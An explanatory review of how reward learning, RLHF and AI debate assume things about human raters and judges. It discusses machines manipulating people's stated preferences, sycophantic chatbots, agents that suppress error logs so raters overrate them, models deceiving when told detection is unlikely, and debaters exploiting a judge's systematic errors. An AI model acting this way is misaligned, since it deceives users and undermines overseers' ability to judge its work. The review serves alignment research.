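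A designer could tolerate small disagreements. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well their results survive when B and C agree only approximately. With these numbers, a tolerance of 20 percentage points would let the machine leave her alone and still block the full dose. But it would also allow a weaker dose that made her say yes 64% of the time, and under the mixed rule any dose scores above zero once she says yes more than 61% of the time. A tolerance between 14 and 17 points would let the machine leave her alone and block every dose that scores above zero, but to choose it the designer would already have to know how wrong Q is.

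Another option is to derive the prior from B, which Everitt and Hutter sketch and use in their experiment. If she says yes 30% of the time when left alone, and her answers are correct 80% of the time under Q, then the prior probability that she likes heroin must be 17%. With that prior, leaving her alone passes the test and the dose still fails.

This repair moves the error from Q into the prior. Suppose 40% of people like her enjoy heroin, but only 60% of those who do admit it, and 10% of the rest say yes by mistake. The group as a whole would also say yes 30% of the time, so the machine's estimate of how many enjoy heroin would be 17% instead of 40%. Sometimes no prior can make Q always agree with P. If the canteen varies which dish is next to the till, Q will disagree with P on some days whatever the prior, even though the machine has done nothing to the woman who eats there.

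The machine therefore has to distinguish a manipulated person from a person whom Q describes badly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of problem has no general solution. Every possible reward function has an opposite that, with a matching pattern of corruption, produces identical observations. So without assumptions about the corruption, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

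They also show that the agent can learn the true reward if it observes each state's reward either from somewhere known to be safe or from more than 2q places, at most q of which give corrupt readings. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. These assumptions suit faulty sensors, which distort what the agent sees from particular places. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues think that an irrational human probably calls for different assumptions. Someone's bias can affect her choices everywhere, and then most observations would be biased too.

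So the disagreement is more useful as information for the designer than as a rule for the machine. If P is accurate and disagrees with Q about people the machine has not influenced, the designer knows that Q or the prior needs work. If the gap then jumps from 14 points to 56 after a particular action, that action deserves investigation. The designer can conclude little from the absence of a gap, since the grocery assistant's models agreed at β = 2.2 even when Q was false.

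### Unbiased learning and forced answers

In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post, Christiano gave an answer to manipulation that did not involve comparing two models. He called a learning process unbiased if it conserves expected evidence for any sequence of actions, and argued that a machine meets this condition if it treats the person's values as already fixed before its first action.

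Armstrong replied that this would not be enough to make a machine behave well. His counterexample, which came from Taylor, was a machine that forces someone to answer a question at random. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) lists five things a machine could do if it learned about values by questioning people. It could not ask, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires her to give the opposite one. If the machine initially assigns equal probability to two sets of values, none of these actions shifts its expected belief.

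Everitt and Hutter's test has the same weakness. Suppose a device makes the person in the heroin example say yes 44% of the time, whether or not she likes heroin. P and Q then agree exactly, so the device passes the test. If the machine later uses Q to interpret her answer, a yes raises the probability that she likes heroin to 73%, and the machine gives her a dose that it values at +2.3. Her answer was random, so the probability should have stayed at 40%, which makes the dose worth −1. The no-wireheading theorem covers only one action followed by one piece of evidence, so it doesn't apply to this second decision.

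A sensor that reverses its answers can also pass the test. Everitt and Hutter state that in the chess example, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 preserves consistency. After a loss, however, it fails their test, because it would report 1 with probability 2/3 while C gives 1/3. If the two reward functions were equally likely, it would pass, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. They acknowledge that their theorem removes only the incentive to tamper and does not prevent accidental tampering.

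These examples show that conserving expected evidence is not enough. They do not refute Christiano's causal model, because a machine that knew it had forced her answer would learn nothing from it. Such a machine could still do harm in other ways. *Learning desiderata*, a follow-up to Armstrong's post, separates unbiased learning from wanting to learn and from learning safely.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

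Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give precise definitions of both conditions. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, from any point onward, the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever it does:

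Σ P(history given policy) × (average R given history) is the same for every policy

The process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines the probabilities of the reward functions and the agent's history only gives it evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R given history) = Σ P(R given environment) × P(environment given history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

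| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

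In the second case, the parents might disagree, and then the child's choice of parent settles the career, although the child cannot predict which way. In the third, the child picks the easier career by asking the mother. This child would ask her even if asking carried a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts a result certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. The heroin machine that follows the mixed rule is riggable, because its average later belief is 73% if it gives the dose and 32% if it doesn't.

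Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this reward without changing which side it plays. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

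Armstrong and colleagues also tested simple learning agents on a small grid, with money for a banker on one side and a stethoscope for a doctor on the other. When both parents would say "doctor", a riggable agent took the money without asking either. It valued this at 4.9 because it still counted the choice of career as undecided, but its true reward was −0.1. An unriggable agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45, because the experiment defined the mother's answer as correct.

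Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In their example, an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the person would have written if the agent had stayed off. This change makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the heroin example, the machine would act on what she would have said if it had left her alone, which P can predict.

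*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this remedy with Christiano's approach of treating values as fixed and updating on what people do. Christiano's approach still needs a designer to supply Q, and the usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, does not describe the answers of someone the agent has manipulated. The counterfactual remedy needs no such model, but it does need a stable way of predicting what would have happened otherwise, and it may lead the agent to ignore a correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy. With either approach, the agent may still have an incentive to seek more information about people's preferences, and might interrogate them by force.

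Neither approach corrects for a person's ordinary irrationality. Nobody has manipulated the woman in the canteen, so a machine that takes her undisturbed choices at face value will still conclude that she prefers cake. A designer who noticed that P and Q disagreed about her could revise Q. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. If the designer revises Q whenever the two models disagree, the machine may be able to choose which revision it gets by causing some disagreements and preventing others.

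## What does reward modeling assume about the people who rate?

The agents discussed so far both predict people and interpret them. Reward modeling divides this work between the reward model, which interprets human comparisons, and the AI system, which trains to score well on the reward model. Companies train chatbots this way and usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fixed human model, Q, is the formula that turns the comparisons into scores.

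### One formula for every rater

A rater sees two outputs, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each output a score, r, and predicts her choice with the logistic formula, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

Q(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and, usually, one β for all raters and comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

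Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she thinks antibiotics will cure her cold. One answer agrees with her, and another explains that antibiotics do not work on viruses. If the raters thought it over, they would value the correction by 1 point more, and at β = 1 they would pick the agreeing answer 27% of the time. But the agreeing answer sounds kinder, and they actually pick it 60% of the time. The reward model learns

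r(agrees) − r(corrects) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The bias has become a value. As in the canteen, more comparisons would make this number more precise without correcting its sign.

Training then magnifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of RLHF in which the AI system ends up with

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × r)

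Here k is how strongly training favors high scores. If the chatbot agreed with such users 30% of the time before training, then at k = 5 it agrees 76% of the time afterwards, even though raters favored agreement in only 60% of their choices. A chatbot that started at 1% would reach only 7%. A model that already assigns high probability to the correct answers is therefore less likely to become sycophantic, that is, to endorse users' beliefs even when they are wrong.

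Agreement can also win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than correction. Suppose an agreeing answer competes with ten equally common corrections. It beats each of the nine clumsy ones 57% of the time but loses to the tenth, which is excellent, 98% of the time. It wins 51.5% of comparisons overall, yet the average correction scores 0.14 higher, because the formula turns a lopsided result into a large score difference. Gentle training would then reduce agreement. A few excellent corrections in the comparisons can therefore outweigh raters' mild bias against correction.

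Assuming a single β can also distort the learned rewards, even when raters have no such bias. Suppose they value friendliness and accuracy equally, at 1 point each. They notice friendliness easily, so β is 3 when two answers differ only in friendliness, and they choose the friendlier one 95% of the time. Accuracy is hard to check, so β is 0.3 when the answers differ only in accuracy, and they choose the more accurate one only 57% of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 throughout assigns 3 points to friendliness and 0.3 to accuracy. Milli and colleagues found that a wrong β could leave a robot's ranking of actions intact, but their robot's β was wrong by the same factor everywhere.

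*Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book points out that one number has to combine the effects of the rater's psychology, her culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues go further in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that raters often have no settled preference to report. People answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from contextual cues, and this is common for the value judgments that matter most to alignment. The logistic formula would score those answers like any others.

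### Who holds the assumption and who holds the knowledge

In inverse reinforcement learning, the same machine interprets people with Q and acts. In RLHF, the reward model contains Q, while the AI system that trains against it may have its own detailed picture of people, P. A language model's training text includes a great deal about flattery, sales technique and what busy readers overlook. If the model can predict which errors a rater would miss, using those predictions raises its reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so the model can learn to do this without a plan to deceive anyone.

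The result resembles Taylor's mixed rule, but the heroin machine had both models available. In RLHF, the reward model never receives what the AI system has learned about raters, and the AI system receives only a score, so nothing in training compares what the system has learned with what the reward model assumes.

Comparing their predictions might not help anyway. In the antibiotics example, the reward model and an AI system that understood the raters perfectly would both predict 60% for the agreeing answer, so Everitt and Hutter's consistency test would detect no problem. The predictions would differ only where no set of scores could reproduce the choices, as with the person with circular preferences.

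### Raters who see only part of what happened

The usual theory of RLHF assumes that raters see everything the AI does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. Its rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the value she expects under that belief. Standard training still treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good the AI's behavior looks to her.

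When a run looks better than it was, she overestimates it by the difference, and when it looks worse, she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the AI's policy looks better to the rater, and she overestimates it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the AI's policy is actually worse, and she underestimates it by less on average.

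The second is a failure even though it leaves her better informed, because the AI gives up something she values to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem covers unlimited comparisons in cases where what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity:

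apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has the higher apparent value but the lower true value, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The run is worth 11 if CUDA installs, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, and −4 if the installation fails and the log shows the error. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 if it carries an extra penalty of 1.

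A log that mentions only the drivers might mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater considers these equally likely, she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A hidden failure therefore gets a higher rating than a visible one, which she values at −4. This happens whenever the probability she assigns to a hidden failure is below 5 / (5 + penalty for hiding), which here is 83%.

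| The agent's plan | True value, 50% chance of success | How it looks if her suspicion is 50% | True value, 10% chance of success | How it looks if her suspicion is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success and failure are equally likely and the rater is moderately suspicious, the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. When success is unlikely and the rater is very suspicious, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping there looks like a cover-up, so the agent engages in overjustification by attempting a further installation, which will probably fail, and logging the failure.

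When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated comparisons with these probabilities, the agents made exactly these choices. Giving the reward learner the rater's true beliefs did not stop the first agent from hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the learner cannot tell from the rater's comparisons how much she would mind the suppression when the installation succeeds.

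Making raters more suspicious does not always correct their judgments. A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even from an incomplete log. But training changes how often the agent hides errors, so a level of suspicion that was right at the start can soon be too low.

### Raters who look ahead

A rater who sees everything the AI did may still misjudge what it will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who watches a clip of flawless driving on the cliff road may prefer that road because it is faster. A car trained on her preference may then take the cliff road and, if it drives less well than the one in the clip, go over the edge.

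The standard formula adds up the rewards within each clip, as though raters ignored what comes next. Dandekar and colleagues keep the logistic form but replace those rewards with each action's value if the AI afterwards behaves as the rater expects. In their account, the ideal rater correctly predicts what the AI will be able to do, not what a perfect AI would do. If her estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − discount factor) in total reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 can lower the total by up to 10. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons and an AI that learns a separate choice for each situation.

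In an experiment with simulated raters, accurate beliefs about an agent's ability usually produced the best agent, but not always. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs and took a fixed share of its steps at random. When half its steps were random, the trained agent averaged −7.36 if the raters knew this and −8.45 if they assumed it never slipped. The drop was larger for an agent that took no random steps, from 7.92 to 3.49 or lower when raters expected slips. But with 10% random steps, raters who assumed the agent never slipped produced a better one (3.11) than raters who knew the true rate (1.47).

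They also checked whether such beliefs affect real people. They recruited 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

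After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who saw the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the crash will be the more cautious of the two 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study is good evidence that a vivid demonstration can shift ratings, but it does not show how much an ordinary rater's beliefs distort them.

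Raters who consider what their choices will lead to cause problems for reward modeling even when their expectations are right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The standard formula treats whatever she chooses as good in itself.

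Their formal example has three states, which can represent a person's weeks. An ordinary week is worth 0 to her, and after each one she has a 10% chance of being able to prepare for a holiday. A week of packing is worth −1, the holiday week that follows is worth 25, and then ordinary life resumes. A full cycle takes 12 weeks on average and is worth 24, or 2 per week.

Now suppose a rater compares single steps by where they lead. Counting everything that follows, a week of packing is worth 20 more than an ordinary week, and the holiday is worth 23 more. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard reward model with unlimited comparisons of this kind learns exactly these numbers, apart from a constant. An AI that can prolong the packing then compares two plans:

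packing forever = 20 per week

taking the holidays = (10 × 0 + 20 + 23) / 12 ≈ 3.6 per week

It keeps her packing, which is really worth −1 per week to her, the lowest possible average. A much smaller error would have the same result. If the reward model had the other two values right, any score for packing above about 2.3 would be enough.

With longer clips, the reward model learns a mixture of what things are worth in themselves and what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues show that in this example even a slight mixture can be disastrous if the final reward is large and rare enough. Their proof covers only the three-state case, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unpleasant step toward them is easy to prolong. The problem has more room to develop when training an agent that runs for weeks than when training a chatbot that finishes a task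 in one reply, where there is little.

### Do deployed models flatter and mislead?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give flattery a higher score than correction. They modified factual questions so that the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

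On the remaining prompts, the reward models favored correction. The researchers had a model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer flattered the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. So RLHF can increase or reduce flattery, depending on which answers the reward model favors, though a model with full RLHF training flattered more overall than the version before that training.

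The bias seems to come partly from the raters. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues analyzed human comparison data from the AI company Anthropic and found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like an answer that feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do, but this remains a conjecture.

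In the best-known case in a deployed product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, public accounts attribute such failures to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) also reviews tests from 2025. In one, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In another, models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was telling the story.

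These tests show that the behavior occurs, but not that RLHF caused it. Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier evidence linking the two as mostly observational. The 100% figure is a maximum, not a typical rate, and newer models have been released since the tests.

There is less evidence about AI systems that hide failures from raters. Lang and colleagues mention an early experiment in which people misread the movements of a simulated robot hand, and two 2024 studies that found that deceptive behavior emerged when raters had limited information or time. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. This behavior is closer to what their theorem describes, but the report does not show that o1 learned it because of raters' blind spots.

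A designer can counteract flattery by subtracting points from answers that endorse a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the chatbot at its original 30%. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty for each prompt stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested their version in training. Their version needs a detector that recognizes both the user's false belief and a soft endorsement of it, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

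### Is flattery a stable product of a false model?

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that flattery and deception persist because the AI system being trained, rather than the reward model, has a false model of the feedback it receives. They argue that better rewards may not stop these behaviors.

Their agent can agree with a mistaken user or answer honestly. It believes that approval of the two trades off exactly. If agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. In reality, the two approval rates can vary independently. The agent estimates θ from its own experience:

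θ = (share of agreeing answers) × (approval rate for agreement) + (share of honest answers) × (1 − approval rate for honesty)

Suppose raters approve 80% of honest answers and 60% of agreeing ones. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. At these rates, an agent that agrees more than 75% of the time gets stuck agreeing, even though honesty would win more approval. If both approval rates are below one half, the agent switches back and forth. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if raters approve honest answers more than half the time and agreeing ones less than half the time.

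The mathematics is sound, but it does not explain the flattery in the antibiotics example. Agreement wins 60% of comparisons there and honesty 40%, so an agent with a perfectly accurate model of the feedback would flatter too. Xu and colleagues prove that, without any misspecification, their agent flatters whenever flattery brings more reward. And when raters choose directly between the two answers, the approval rates must add up to 100%, which makes the agent's assumption true. The trap arises only when raters judge each answer separately, as with a thumbs-up button, and the agent cannot represent approval of the two as independent.

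Their experiments covered six models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. In each run, a model made 50 choices between honesty and flattery and could see the results of its last ten. As the theory predicted, the models were almost always honest when only honesty was likely to win approval, varied widely between runs when both choices were likely to, and switched most often when neither was. But the models would produce a similar pattern if they followed a much simpler rule of repeating a choice that won approval and changing after one that did not, so the match is weak evidence that they held the false belief the theory describes.

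In a second experiment, the models could deceive, gaining 100 if they got away with it and losing 100 if caught, or be honest for a guaranteed 10. Deception has the higher expected payoff if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Models whose prompts made them overconfident deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, and models with pessimistic prompts almost never did. Xu and colleagues conclude that beliefs built into a system can make it safe whatever the real chance of being caught. But the prompts supplied those beliefs, so the result may mostly show that the models followed their prompts.

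Neither experiment changed a model's weights or used human raters. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update does not settle the question either, because the company restored an earlier version instead of retraining the flattering one. A direct test would be to take a model that RLHF had made sycophantic, continue training it with raters who approved of both honesty and flattery but of honesty more often, and check whether it kept flattering.

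## What does debate assume about the judge?

Reward modeling goes wrong when raters miss something, such as a failure that a log leaves out. Debate brings in a second AI system that has a reason to point it out. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. The game has five rules:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
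3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each system trains to win as often as it can.

Only training needs the debates. Afterwards, a system can simply give its answer from the second step.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows only the line of argument the debaters chose, without comparing all the beaches, prices and climates. If both debaters always choose their best reply, that one line is evidence about all the others they could have taken. Similarly, an amateur can learn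 which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a single game.

### What the theorem proves

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with H, a program that quickly labels any statement true or false. By itself, H can answer only easy questions (the class P). If an AI system may offer it a piece of evidence x to check, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify (the class NP). If a second system may respond with y, the first one wins when

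there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = true

Each further turn adds a "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are up to 100 and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the counts for the halves must be false too. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After at most seven splits, a single number remains, and H checks whether it is prime.

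If H makes one mistake and takes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime, the debate gives the wrong count every time, even though H is right about the other 99 numbers up to 100. There are 25 primes in that range, but Alice loses if she says 25, because Bob can steer the debate to 91, where H contradicts her. She wins if she says 26, because H agrees with her about 91 and she tells the truth about every other number.

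This example does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns what follows from H's verdicts, and the designer can choose an H that suits the problem. A designer cannot choose how people judge, so debate's Q, the premise that honest argument beats dishonest argument, must hold for the actual judge when both sides play as well as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim. If it holds, they hope that in equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

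Unlike the heroin machine, a debater does not contain Q. Q appears only in the designer's argument that training will reward honesty. A debater's P is its knowledge of what persuades the real judge, which it learns from its wins and losses. It can exploit a judge's mistake without detecting any contradiction, because it only needs to have learned that the exploit wins.

Everitt and Hutter's consistency test can't be applied here, because Q gives no probabilities to compare with P. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, since human time is expensive. But even a perfect predictor would reproduce the judge's mistakes.

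### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

If a judge assesses 90% of claims correctly and errs at random on the rest, a liar has a 10% chance of winning whatever it says, so honesty is clearly the better strategy. A majority vote of five such judges would be right 99% of the time.

The other judge is always wrong about the same 10% of claims, and the debaters have learned which ones. If a liar can choose among 20 arguments, each resting on one false claim, and each claim has a 10% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, then

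chance that at least one argument works = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Four more judges with the same blind spots would not change this figure.

An honest opponent might make it harder for a liar to win by exploiting the judge's errors. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of claims, and the liar can choose among 20 arguments that each rest on two false claims. If the opponent picks which claim the judge will rule on, the liar needs an argument in which the judge is wrong about both. If the judge's errors are independent, only 1% of arguments qualify, and the liar's chance of having one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the judge is instead wrong about whole topics, a judge who is wrong about one claim in an argument will usually be wrong about the other too. The liar's chance then rises toward 88%, which is what it would be if one error were enough. A designer who knows only the judge's average accuracy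 cannot tell which case applies.

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, produced errors of this kind. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Given random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the lying program did not have to commit in advance.

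Debate removed most of the errors. The lies that still succeeded mostly involved 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, whereas the classifier's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let the programs reveal only bright pixels, which kept the honest program from showing a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect when AI agents do safety research. Optimization removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they are likely to miss.

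### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate needs more than a judge who never errs. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which the debaters and judges were all people. Barnes and Christiano had found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For instance, they used cross-examination against debaters who changed what they meant halfway through. The organizers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which does not know what has been said since.

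They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error somewhere, without either side knowing where. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater can quickly test the number and find that it is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to find out which, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime.

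If one step in a thousand is false and the judge has time to check 20 at random, the judge finds the flaw 2% of the time. The rest of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, but the opponent insists that something in the argument must be wrong. The judge would see the same thing if a liar were attacking an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring a number is harder than testing whether it is prime. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

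The original theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so they can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without this power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

Honest arguments were also hard to judge. One already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favor the honest side at the end, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

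### Paying for errors in probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in steps a person could judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that avoids this by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can answer. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if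 she has the direction right.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice offers ten subclaims and neither side knows which one is false, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one is false. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point, and she gains almost nothing.

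The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can break her claim into subclaims she can answer and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim that most studies show this has a stability of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a stability of 10, which is worse. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, and Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice.

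But the incentives can be very weak. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of 1 / ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, whereas the last question alone can be worth up to 1. Bob's estimates have to be very accurate to preserve this small advantage, and the proof's bound on his computation grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), which is about 17 million in this example. The bound also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per level. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

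The proof also treats the human answer to the last question as the truth. So the protocol addresses the debaters' limits but not the judge's, and its largest reward depends on the human judge's answer to a question that Alice has steered the debate toward. If the judge is wrong about that question, Bob can protect himself only by predicting the mistake, and both sides would then be arguing from what the judge believes.

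### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving addressed this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. His protocol lets one debater, Bob, choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the human's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

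In the prime-counting debate, an ε of 1% lets Bob overrule the judge about one number. Alice can no longer win by claiming exactly 26 primes up to 100, since Bob can overrule the verdict on 91, and she can't win with the true count of 25 either. She can win with "at least 20", because changing one verdict cannot bring the count below 20. The protocol's answers are therefore less precise, but they don't depend on any single judgment.

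A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge is asked. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may bring them very different ones. If every debate ends on a question from the remaining 1%, the judge is always wrong. Designers can observe which questions their debaters bring to the judge, but Irving notes that they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

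A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε where no answer key exists. One suggestion in the discussion was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This would base ε on what the system needs rather than on how often people err. The same commenter worried that the answers bearing on any one question are such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob might be able to overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose however good her case was. That depends on whether Bob chooses which answers to overrule before or after seeing the question, and on how narrowly the designer defines the range of questions.

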